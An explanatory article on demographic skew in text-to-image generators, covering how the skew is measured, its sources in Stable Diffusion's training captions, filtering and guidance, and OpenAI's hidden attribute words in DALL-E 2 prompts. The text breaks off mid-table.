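# Demographic skew in text-to-image outputs and the use of attribute modifiers in prompts to counter it

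## How a prompt becomes an image, and how demographic skew is counted

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. If a user enters "a doctor" twenty times, the model returns twenty different pictures. The coats, rooms and lighting vary, but the doctor often varies much less. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that, with one wording of the prompt, 8.8% of the doctors generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, were women.

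The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify gender, age or skin colour, but a picture of a face has to show them, so the model fills them in. A prompt like this is a plain prompt (usually "underspecified" in papers). Demographic skew is a lopsided mix of apparent gender, race, skin tone or age across the images it produces. Since 2022, when DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public, users and developers have tried to counter the skew with attribute modifiers, which are words, phrases or learned tokens that set or vary a demographic attribute.

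*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) draws on earlier work to distinguish two possible responses to an open prompt. In "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the image stays ambiguous, for example by showing the doctor from behind. In "ambiguity in, diversity out", a batch of images covers the possibilities. People use attribute modifiers to get the second response.

### From words to picture

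The image network cannot use words directly. A neural network called a text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that guides every later step. FLUX.1-dev, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has two text encoders. One summarizes the whole prompt in 768 numbers, and the other encodes the text piece by piece (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*).

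The picture starts as random noise. At each step the image network takes in the noisy picture and the embedding, and predicts how to change the picture so that it looks a little less like noise and a little more like what the prompt describes. The program makes a small change in that direction and repeats. For FLUX and similar models the rule is

x(t − Δt) = x(t) − Δt · v(x(t), t, c)

where x(t) is the picture at time t, which runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished), c is the embedding and v is the network's prediction. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used 21 such steps on FLUX.1-dev.

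When a model generates several images from the prompt "a doctor", only the starting noise differs, while the embedding and the network stay the same. If 90% of the doctors are men, then nine in ten of the noise patterns became a man when guided by that embedding. This proportion depends on the training images, their captions and the encoder. Changing the words of the prompt can produce a different person from the same noise. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) ran two nearly synonymous prompts from identical noise, and in some of the pairs the person's gender changed while the pose stayed the same.

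One setting matters a good deal for skew: guidance strength. In the standard method the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

v = v(empty) + w · (v(prompt) − v(empty))

When w is 1, the model uses the prediction it makes with the prompt, unchanged. Higher values (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used 3.5 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large) make images match the words more closely and vary less. Strong guidance therefore helps an added word such as "female" take effect, but without such a word it tends to push images of "a doctor" towards the model's most typical doctor.

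In the systems of 2022 the user's words mostly went straight to the encoder. Many newer ones involve a large language model. It may sit in front of the generator and write a longer prompt, or it may replace the encoder, in which case its internal numbers steer the image and no second prompt need ever exist as text. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, describe four recent systems: SANA uses Gemma-2 as its encoder, Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 use Qwen2.5-VL, and FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small, with the option of lengthening the prompt first. A language model in this position can also take in a system prompt, standing instructions from the developer that it reads together with the user's prompt. Park and colleagues write the process in two stages:

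e = f(u; s) and x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt, s the system prompt, e the embedding, ε the random noise and x the image.

Attribute modifiers act on the first stage, but at different points. A fixed phrase, such as "from diverse racial groups", is added to u and is the same every time. A sampled modifier is also added to u, but a random draw picks the term for each image, such as "female" for one and "Black" for the next. Prompt rewriting replaces u with a language model's longer version. A new system prompt changes s and leaves the user's words unchanged. A learned token is a set of numbers produced by training on example images. It enters alongside the numbers for the real words, but corresponds to no word in the dictionary.

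The fixed phrase and the sampled modifier look alike on the page, but they put the element of chance in different places. After a fixed phrase, the mix still depends on what the model makes of the word "diverse". With a sampled modifier somebody sets the odds outside the model, and the mix comes out as planned provided each image shows what its term names. De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023), in *DiffusionWorldViewer*, built a tool on this principle. The user selects a target mix, and "weighted dice throws" pick one gender, one race and one age term per image. (The tool then steers the denoising towards those terms instead of writing them into the prompt.)

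### Labelling the people in the images

Counting skew requires three things, each of which leaves room for error: many images from the same prompt, a demographic label for each person in them, and a reference distribution to compare each group's share with.

Twenty images give only a rough estimate of demographic skew. If a generator is evenly balanced, the 95% margin of error at that sample size is about 22 percentage points either way. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used 100 images for each occupation and model, which gives a margin of about 9.8 points. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) used 500 per prompt, which reduces it to about 4.4. Many of the skews are large enough to detect with smaller samples. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used only 50 images for each of 30 professions on each of four models, and more than 110 of the 120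 combinations differed significantly from an even split.

The measured skew also depends on how the prompt is worded, and generating more images doesn't correct for that. Seshadri and colleagues tried four prompts for doctors on the same model. One produced the 8.8% figure for women, and the others gave 12.6%, 38.2% and 53.4%. A single figure for how a model depicts doctors is therefore suspect unless it averages over several phrasings, and measuring a modifier's effect requires comparing results from the same prompt with and without it.

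Most studies label the images with a face classifier, usually FairFace, which sorts faces into two genders, nine age bands and seven racial groups. Others put questions about each image to a vision-language model, a language model that also takes pictures as input. Park and colleagues used Llama 3.2, then repeated the labelling with two more models and reported agreement rates of 82% and 91%. Human labelling is slower and not obviously more reliable. When Fraser and colleagues labelled images from three generators themselves, with three people labelling each image, their agreement on gender ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on skin colour was only 0.54 to 0.64, partly because the lighting varied.

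None of these labels can be right or wrong about anyone's identity, because the generated face doesn't belong to a real person. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) describes the gender label as a record of how an image encodes gender visually. A classifier with only two gender categories cannot label anyone as non-binary, whatever the image looks like. Race is even harder to label. The 19 people whom Wei and colleagues asked to sort faces identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The study merged those three groups into "Others", which is statistically sensible but means that such a count could hardly show whether adding "Latino" to a prompt had worked.

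Even where the categories are sound, small classifier errors distort the result in a predictable direction. Teo and colleagues had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion faces by hand, then ran a classifier with an average accuracy of about 98.7%. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", the true share of women was 18.6%, but the classifier's figure was 20.3%, which made the generator look fairer than it is. The classifier mistook about 2.5% of men for women and almost no women for men, so among 81 men and 19 women, it would count about two men as women.

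If the two error rates are known, simple algebra undoes most of this:

true share = (measured share − b) / (a − b)

where a is the chance that the classifier labels a woman correctly and b the chance that it labels a man as a woman. In the tests by Teo and colleagues, a correction of this kind brought the 20.3% back to 18.7%. It has not become universal: *Debias Anything* (2026) still reported FairFace results without it.

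FairFace classifies clear cases well. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested it on 1,832 generated faces and found it was right about race 95.7% of the time and gender 99.7%. DeepFace, another common classifier, was right 87.7% and 92.7% of the time. The test probably somewhat overstates FairFace's accuracy in everyday use. It counted a label as correct if it matched the prompt, such as "three Black women", and faces generated from such prompts may be easier to classify than faces from a plain prompt. The test also left out Latino and Middle Eastern faces. FairFace is least accurate on age. Wei and colleagues measured its accuracy at 73% across three sets of real photographs, though most of its mistakes fell in the neighbouring age band.

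### Turning the counts into a score

The share of women in a set of images measures skew only when compared with a reference distribution. The most common reference is equal shares. Wei and colleagues compared their faces with the world's population, De Simone and colleagues offer the US census as an option, and Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, used US labour statistics. People disagree about which of these a generator should match, and a reference can be hard to define even when it is used only for measurement. For "cleaner", *Newer Is Not Fairer* used 46% women, an average over two job categories with very different gender mixes, and advised caution because nobody knows which kind of cleaner the word evokes.

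Two scores recur in this literature. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of images spreads over k groups. With p for the share of each group, and the sum running over all the groups,

H = −Σ p log p / log k

Dividing by log k makes H range from 0, when every image shows the same group, to 1, when all groups have equal shares. For 90% men and 10% women, H = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) / log 2 ≈ 0.47.

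*Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Fair Discrepancy score, also called "Fairness Discrepancy". It is the straight-line distance between the measured shares and the reference shares. For a 90/10 split against 50/50, both shares are off by 0.4, so the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57. The largest possible distance for two groups is about 0.71, at 100/0. Dividing the first distance by the second gives 0.8, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one group only).

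| Split between two groups | Entropy | Fair Discrepancy, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 60/40 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| 100/0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

Entropy falls as skew increases, while the other score rises. Entropy is also much less sensitive to mild skew, and is still 0.88 at a 70/30 split. When equal shares are the reference, neither score depends on which group is larger, so a modifier that turned 90% men into 90% women would not change either score.

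Small batches inflate the apparent skew. A generator with even odds produces a five-five split in only about a quarter of ten-image batches, and its scaled Fair Discrepancy over such batches averages about 0.25, not 0. Park and colleagues made ten images per prompt, so scores calculated separately for each prompt from batches of that size need to be compared with the score expected from chance alone.

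The most serious mistake in counting skew is pooling images from different prompts, because opposite skews can cancel out. If a model always shows men for five occupations and women for five others, the pooled images split 50/50, with an entropy of 1 and a Fair Discrepancy of 0. Scored separately, the occupations have an average entropy of 0, the worst possible, because no single prompt ever produces a mix of men and women. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a milder case. Men appeared in 61.0% of its 965 images overall, but in 93.0% of those for stereotypically male jobs and 22.5% of those for stereotypically female ones.

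What a user sees depends on the individual prompt and the number of images returned. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the pooled demographic mix from coverage, the chance that a group appears at least once in a batch. If a group has probability q of appearing in each image, its coverage in a batch of M images is 1 − (1 − q)^M. If women make up 10% of the doctors generated, a batch of four images includes at least one woman about 34% of the time, and a batch of twenty does about 88% of the time.

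Pooling counts across images can also hide sameness within a single image. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön took their earlier method, which shifts the whole prompt's embedding towards a demographic group, and tested it on scenes with several people. On FLUX.1-dev, it cut the pooled racial imbalance from 0.75 to 0.08, where 0 is balanced. But entropy within each image, counted over race and gender together, fell from 0.52 to 0.29 because people in the same scene now tended to look alike.

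Counting attributes one at a time also hides gaps. A set of faces could be half women and half Black yet contain no Black women. Wei and colleagues examined combinations of attributes across eight models and found that young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce.

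## Stable Diffusion: where the skew of a plain prompt comes from

Most companies keep their training images private, so outsiders can count the doctors in a generator's output but not in its training data. Stable Diffusion is the main exception, because its early versions were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers could search by keyword. Researchers can therefore look for the source of the skew in the captions, the text encoder and the denoising steps, as well as in the finished pictures.

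### Early audits and newer counts

In an early audit, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of the face of" people in ten occupations, generated 100 images of each, and compared them with 2021 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 99% of the software developers in the images were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants in the images were female. The model made most of its cooks non-white and most of its chefs white, although in the real workforce a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white. Bianchi and colleagues read this as a sign that the model's images reflect a job's prestige as well as its actual staffing.

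They labeled the faces with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared numerical space, and whose text half is also the text encoder in early Stable Diffusion. They averaged CLIP's numbers for photographs of people who had identified as white, Black or Asian, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. This measure is crude because it has only three options and no category for Latino people, so the 99% is best read as "nearly all".

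In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues did a much broader study, covering 146 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. They ran a captioning program over the images and counted how often the captions said "woman" or "man", rather than sorting faces into categories. "Woman" made up 38.0% of these mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5% for version 2 and 20.0% for DALL-E 2, while the average share of women in the same occupations was 47.0%. A second program, which described each person's appearance in a word or two, gave similar shares, although fewer than half of its answers mentioned gender.

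To study gender and ethnicity together, Luccioni and colleagues also generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that named combinations of the two. They grouped the images into 24 clusters by visual similarity and checked which clusters the occupation images fell into. All three systems under-represented marginalized groups, to different extents.

Those systems all date from 2022. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested four generations of Stable Diffusion, ending with SD 3 Medium from 2024, on prompts for 20 occupations, each worded in five gender-neutral ways.

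| Model | Men in the images | Shortfall of women against the US workforce | Faces labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 56.7% |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 60.7% |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 62.0% |

Women are 48% of US scientists but were between 1% and 18% of the generated ones, depending on the model. They are 82% of US social workers but were 22% of those SD 2.1 generated. An exaggerated stereotype can't explain the social worker result, since the model showed a mostly female job as mostly male, which looks more like a general default to men.

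These figures are less certain than they look. The labels came from DeepFace, run with a setting that returns a label even when it finds no clear face. A manual check of 50 images agreed with DeepFace on 48, but that sample is too small to show whether its errors favour men. The study also generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels, smaller than SDXL's intended size, which may have hurt SDXL in the comparison.

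*BiasIG* (2026) found the sexes relatively balanced in SDXL and six other models, with SD 1.5 the only exception, and found the main skew in race and age. Prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, the share of men in SDXL's images varied across prompt wordings, with an average standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

Gender skew also appears in a more recent model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested 33 occupations on a version of FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1. At the most skewed of five guidance settings, the occupations were on average 44.3 points away from an even gender split, or roughly 94 to 6. The figure for SD 1.5 was 32.5 points, though over a different range of settings.

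Results for race differ even more. *Newer Is Not Fairer* labelled 59.1% of its faces white and 13% to 18% Asian, depending on the model. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found that more than half of Stable Diffusion's occupational portraits showed Asian people. Both studies found few Black people (9.7% and 5%, respectively).

### Captions that mention gender

*Bias in Generative AI* reports that Google image searches for the same occupations returned a gender mix close to that of the real population, which is a reason to doubt that Stable Diffusion's skew comes simply from copying the web. However, Google's results are not Stable Diffusion's training set, which Seshadri and colleagues examined directly.

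For each of 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues searched LAION for captions containing the occupation's name and drew 500 of the matching images at random. They then generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". On both sides they kept only pictures with a single face whose gender CLIP judged with at least 90% confidence. Their measure of amplification was

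A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. If 25% of the training engineers are women but only 10% of the generated ones, then A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. They left out occupations whose skew changed direction between training and generation.

On this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew of its training data by 12.57 points on average. This is puzzling because training pushes a model to match its data.

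Most of the puzzle comes from differences between the prompts and the training captions. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did. In the training images of engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated. Captions differed from prompts in other ways too. Many captions with the word "president" were about the presidents of companies or clubs, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced heads of state.

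Seshadri and colleagues therefore narrowed the training images to those whose captions were more like the prompts. They dropped captions with gender words, picked the 500 captions closest in meaning to the prompt, or did both. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, SD 1.4 |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
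| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

About a third of the apparent amplification remains under the strictest selection of captions. The amount varies by prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Using the captions themselves as prompts removes nearly all of the amplification, partly because many captions state the gender explicitly. For captions without gender words, 2.05 points remain.

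The way people write captions explains why the plain word ends up so lopsided. They tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the LAION sample, 68% of the images of female mechanics had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. Suppose that 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women (an invented figure, for illustration). Captions identify about 14 of the women and 24 of the men by gender. That leaves about 6 women and 56 men whose captions just call them mechanics, so women make up only 10% of the pictures that go with the bare word. In general, if s is the share of women in all the images, and f and m are the chances that a caption states the gender of a woman or a man,

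share of women under the bare word = s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − m)]

This is lower than s whenever f is larger than m. A model can match its training data perfectly and still show women half as often for the prompt "a mechanic" as the training images of mechanics do.

The same captioning habit helps attribute modifiers work, because the model trained on many captions that spell out "female mechanic". When Seshadri and colleagues used captions that stated a gender as prompts, the generated person matched it 98.41% of the time. This is a best case, since the model had trained on those same captions.

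Race can be much harder to change with a modifier. Bianchi and colleagues found that "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and that most images for "a white poor person" still showed them, sometimes with blue eyes. Adding the fixed phrase "from diverse cultures" made the images of software developers and flight attendants more varied, but "terrorist" and "exotic" still produced stereotyped faces. They guess that the model treats "diverse" as meaning "different from white Americans", in which case the phrase would reinforce the stereotype for some prompts.

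### Filtering the training images

Developers can add to the skew by removing pictures from the training data. OpenAI discovered this while preparing DALL-E 2, for which it had built classifiers to filter out violent and sexual images. It had tuned the classifiers to miss as few of these images as possible, so they also discarded many harmless ones. In total, the filters removed about 5% of the dataset.

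To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the other produced almost only men. The likely cause was that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI offered two likely reasons for this difference: the web may show women in sexualized contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased.

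The change in word counts looks small next to the change in the images. If the two words had been equally common beforehand, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of the mentions to about 48%. The filters may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than others, or the model may have magnified a small shift. The word counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. In its example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog images, and a filter removes half of the cat images and three quarters of the dog images. This leaves twice as many cat images as dog images. Counting each remaining dog image twice during training restores the balance.

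With real data nobody has to decide which features to rebalance. OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, adapting the 2019 method of Choi, Grover and colleagues. Each image's weight was then

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories of images, not just the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

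The method only undoes the damage from the filter. It leaves the skew of the original data in place, including the tendency to show a CEO as a man. Stable Diffusion's training images also went through filters that kept "aesthetic" and "safe for work" pictures, and Luccioni and colleagues warn that such filters can have unintended effects.

### Encoder, guidance and preference tuning

After training, skew can first enter through the text encoder. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts, measuring their similarity in the embedding, the denoising and the finished image. Neutral prompts gave images closer to those from the masculine versions. The pattern was already present in the embedding, and it held for three versions of Stable Diffusion with two different encoders. The study concludes that the bias originates in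 the embedding, but its evidence doesn't establish how much of the final skew the embedding causes, because the image network has learned its own associations from LAION.

There is better evidence for the effect of guidance strength. Kim and colleagues generated images for 25 occupations, using four prompt wordings, at low and high guidance. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of the cases where men are the real-world majority, by an average of 18.2 percentage points. Where women are the majority, it increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases, by an average of 13.1 points. The gap was smaller on SD 3, where the majority's share increased in 75.0% of male-majority cases and 70.8% of female-majority cases.

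The reason for this lopsidedness appears to lie in the empty prompt, which guidance uses as its point of comparison. In a simplified model, where all pictures of women fit the prompt equally well and so do all pictures of men, the odds of getting a woman at guidance strength w are

odds(w) = odds(empty) × [odds(prompt) / odds(empty)]^w

Suppose the model produces 60% women with an empty prompt and 55% women with the prompt "a teacher" and no extra guidance. The odds are 1.5 and 1.22. At w = 4 the formula gives odds of 0.66, or about 40% women. Guidance has turned a female majority into a male one, because "teacher" was slightly less female than the empty prompt. (For strongly skewed jobs the formula predicts larger shifts than real models show.)

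The formula also implies a break-even point, where guidance does not change the gender mix because the prompt and the empty prompt give the same share of women. Kim and colleagues found this point at 61% women on SD 3 and 63% on FLUX.2. When they shifted the empty prompt's embedding towards "male", it fell to 52% and 50%, and the asymmetry shrank. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and the effect changed with it. The asymmetry may also help explain why image generators show mostly men in some jobs held mostly by women. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* found a similar asymmetry in 2025. In images of stereotypically male professions, the share of men was 11.94 percentage points higher than in US labour data, while images of stereotypically female professions roughly matched the data.

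Turning guidance down is only a partial remedy. Most of its effect on the gender mix arises at low settings, well below the usual defaults, and lower guidance makes pictures follow the prompt less closely. Guidance also affects the gender mix in corrected models. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of SD 1.5 that other researchers' methods had balanced at a guidance strength of 7.5. As they varied the strength between 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women changed by 13.2 percentage points in one version and 19.3 in the other.

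The number of denoising steps has a smaller effect. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, even well past the point where picture quality stopped improving.

Much less is known about preference tuning, in which developers adjust a generator so that its pictures score higher with a reward model, a program trained to predict which images people like. Many people suspect that this narrows the outputs towards one kind of attractive face, but few direct measurements exist, and the most relevant one concerns video. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) tuned a video generator with three reward models and compared the people in its videos before and after. The gender mix shifted a great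 deal, but tuning made the skew worse with some reward models and reduced it with others, which doesn't support the claim that preference tuning always narrows the mix. All three reward models score still images, so the same could well happen in image generators.

### An automated search for skewed prompts

Nearly all of these measurements use short prompts about occupations, but real users add details that can carry a skew of their own. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) describes a program that looks for such details.

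A language model writes a prompt one piece at a time, under instructions not to mention gender or race. At each step the program keeps the candidates with the highest score:

score = log P(prompt) + λ · log(average P(attribute | image))

The first term is the language model's estimate of how natural the prompt is. The second comes from small classifiers that use the image network's internal numbers to estimate how likely the pictures are to show, say, a man. Raising λ gives skew more weight in the search and natural wording less.

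Plitsis and colleagues collected 100 prompts per condition, removed those that revealed the attribute, and generated ten images from each remaining prompt. They tested SD 1.5 and two debiased versions of it. One has a retrained text encoder, and the other, DiffLens, adjusts the network's activations during generation.

| Model | Men: language model alone | Men: search | Women: language model alone | Women: search |
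|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 69% | 91% | 27% | 66% |
| Retrained encoder | 59% | 76% | 36% | 42% |
| DiffLens | 44% | 67% | 56% | 71% |

With standard occupation prompts, the retrained encoder had given 49% men, which looks like success. The search shows how much of that balance depended on the choice of test prompts. (For women the retrained encoder held up better: the rise from 36% to 42% is within the margin of error.)

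Some ordinary phrases can shift the gender skew. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. "Artist" produced 58% men by itself, 79% men with "focusing intently", and 84% women with "ethereally beautiful". Words about technology and concentration tended to produce more men, and words about crafts, gardens and emotion more women. A language model that lengthens a user's prompt can add such details even if the user didn't ask for them.

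Some of the prompts are less neutral than the method intends. One published example describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", and another puts an engineer in a red dress. At the stronger search setting, Plitsis and colleagues discarded between 10% and 22% of the gender prompts because they revealed the gender, and may have missed a few more. Such prompts would inflate the figures somewhat, but they can't explain the result for "with intense focus", which contains no hint of gender.

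## DALL-E 2: attribute words added without the user seeing them

In July 2022, OpenAI began altering the wording of DALL-E 2 prompts for pictures of people before the model received them. It could do this because, whereas anyone could download Stable Diffusion and change it, DALL-E 2 was available only through OpenAI, so every prompt passed through the company's software.

### From the preview to the announcement

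OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a small group in April 2022. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) put the group at about 400 employees, board members, academics and artists. OpenAI already knew about the skew and described it in a "Risks and Limitations" document published with the preview. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports two of the document's examples: the prompt "a builder" produced only men, and "a flight attendant" only women. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that nobody in the industry had a foolproof answer to bias.

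Preview users also flagged biased images, and OpenAI credits their reports with helping it develop and evaluate a remedy. According to Offert and Phan's *A Sign That Spells* (2022), OpenAI announced the remedy on July 18. OpenAI described it as "a new technique" to make images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique was applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Two days later OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list, and its post *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) listed the technique among its safety measures, with "CEO" as the example.

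Neither post explained what the technique did. "System level" suggests a change to the product around the model, but that could mean altering the prompt, choosing among finished images or something else. Offert and Phan point out that a user who saw the new mix of people might well have concluded that OpenAI had improved its sampling or removed some of the model's bias.

The only result in the announcement was that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not give the number of users, the prompts or the starting rate, and the size of the change is unclear without the starting rate. If the figure is a ratio of two percentages, the starting rate was at most 8.3%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The rate could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%. If OpenAI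 compared odds instead, it could have risen from 40% to 89%.

The figure also measures people's impressions rather than the actual demographic mix. Someone might call a set of four images diverse if it showed three white men and one Black woman. The 12-fold increase is therefore some evidence that people noticed more variety, but it doesn't show each group's share of the images, or whether those shares had moved close to those of the world's population, which was the stated aim. It also doesn't show whether the images still matched the rest of the prompt.

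### Words on signs

Users worked out the method within hours. On the day of the announcement, Andy Baio posted results for the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". According to Offert and Phan, DALL-E 2 returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* shows other users' results for "person holding a sign that says" and "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says", in which words for race or gender occasionally appeared on the sign.

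The trick depends on where the software adds the extra word. If it adds "woman" to the end of "a sign that spells", the model receives "a sign that spells woman", which is a request for a sign showing that word.

DALL-E 2 also tended to write parts of its prompt into pictures. AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* gives several examples, including "a list of common mammals", which produced the labels "Commmals" and "Almals". *Reading tea leaves* suggests this happened because a picture containing the words of the prompt counts as a closer match to it. Letters were often missing or out of order, so "Africa" on one of Baio's signs may have been an attempt at "African".

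Words about race and gender might also have appeared on the signs because many protest signs in web photographs carry them. Running the same prompts before July 18 would have tested this. Even without that comparison, hidden words were the better explanation, because the signs in Baio's results carried the attributes that OpenAI had just said it was diversifying, and people appeared in the images although the prompt mentioned only a sign. The presence of people also suggests that the software sometimes added words to prompts that didn't describe a person.

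When NBC News asked about the rumour, an OpenAI spokesperson replied by email that the company pursued "a range of approaches" and was researching ways to adjust its training data, but did not address hidden words. In September, OpenAI confirmed that the system inserted phrases such as "Black man" and "Asian woman" into prompts that did not specify gender or ethnicity, according to The Verge's *AI art image generator DALL-E access waitlist scrapped*.

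The added words were sampled modifiers. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed who had preview access, described the rumoured version to NBC News as a random choice of "male" or "female", or of "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian". The Verge's examples combine race and gender in one phrase. Offert and Phan say that only some prompts received a keyword. The signs can't show how often this happened, what the full list of terms was or how likely each term was to be chosen.

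### Did the pictures follow the prompts less well?

Woolf also made the first prominent complaint about the technique. On the day of the announcement, he started a Twitter thread saying that the updated DALL-E 2 followed his prompts less accurately than before. Other users replied that they had the same problem, particularly with race and gender.

This is weak evidence of a general decline, because NBC News reports no count of failures and no comparison of the same prompts before and after the change. A few bad batches prove little, and people who have just heard about a change tend to look for its effects. The complaint may also combine pictures that don't match the prompt, such as a "firefighter" who has lost the helmet, with pictures that match it but show someone the user hadn't imagined, such as an Asian woman in a helmet.

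DALL-E 2 was also producing fewer pictures per prompt. The number had dropped from ten to six by June, according to the World Economic Forum's *Give this AI a few words of description* (2022), and was four by July 20. Suppose each picture has a 30% chance of being what the user wanted (an invented figure). A batch of ten then has a 97% chance of containing at least one good picture, but a batch of four has only a 76% chance. Users could easily have felt that DALL-E 2 was getting worse even if each picture was as good as before. This would explain a gradual sense of decline better than a complaint that began on the day of the announcement.

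Still, the complaint had some basis. The extra words became part of the embedding along with the user's own, and the model could attach them to the wrong thing. This happened with the signs, which displayed words that nobody had typed. Hidden modifiers probably spoiled some pictures, but the reports from July 2022 don't show how often.

### The arithmetic of a sampled modifier

How much can random words change the mix? Suppose that a plain prompt gives a share b of women. The software adds a gender word with probability q, choosing "woman" half the time and "man" half the time. Let w be the compliance rate for "woman", meaning the share of those pictures that do show a woman, and m the compliance rate for "man". The new share of women is

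new share = (1 − q)·b + (q/2)·w + (q/2)·(1 − m)

The first term covers prompts the software leaves unchanged. The second covers women who appear because the software added "woman", and the third covers women who appear even though it added "man".

With b = 0.05, q = 0.5, w = 0.9 and m = 0.98, the three terms are 0.025, 0.225 and 0.005, so the share of women rises from 5% to 25.5%. These values are only illustrative, because OpenAI's announcement gives none of them.

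That is five times as many women, but still only about halfway to an even split. The main limit is q, the share of prompts that get an added word. Half of the prompts reach the model unchanged and still produce 95% men. Perfect compliance with the added words would raise the share of women only to 27.5%, while adding a word to every prompt would raise it to 46%.

| Prompts given a gender word | Women, with w = 0.9 and m = 0.98 | Women, with perfect compliance | Batches of four with at least one woman |
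|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 19% |
| 25% | 15.3% | 16.3% | 48% |
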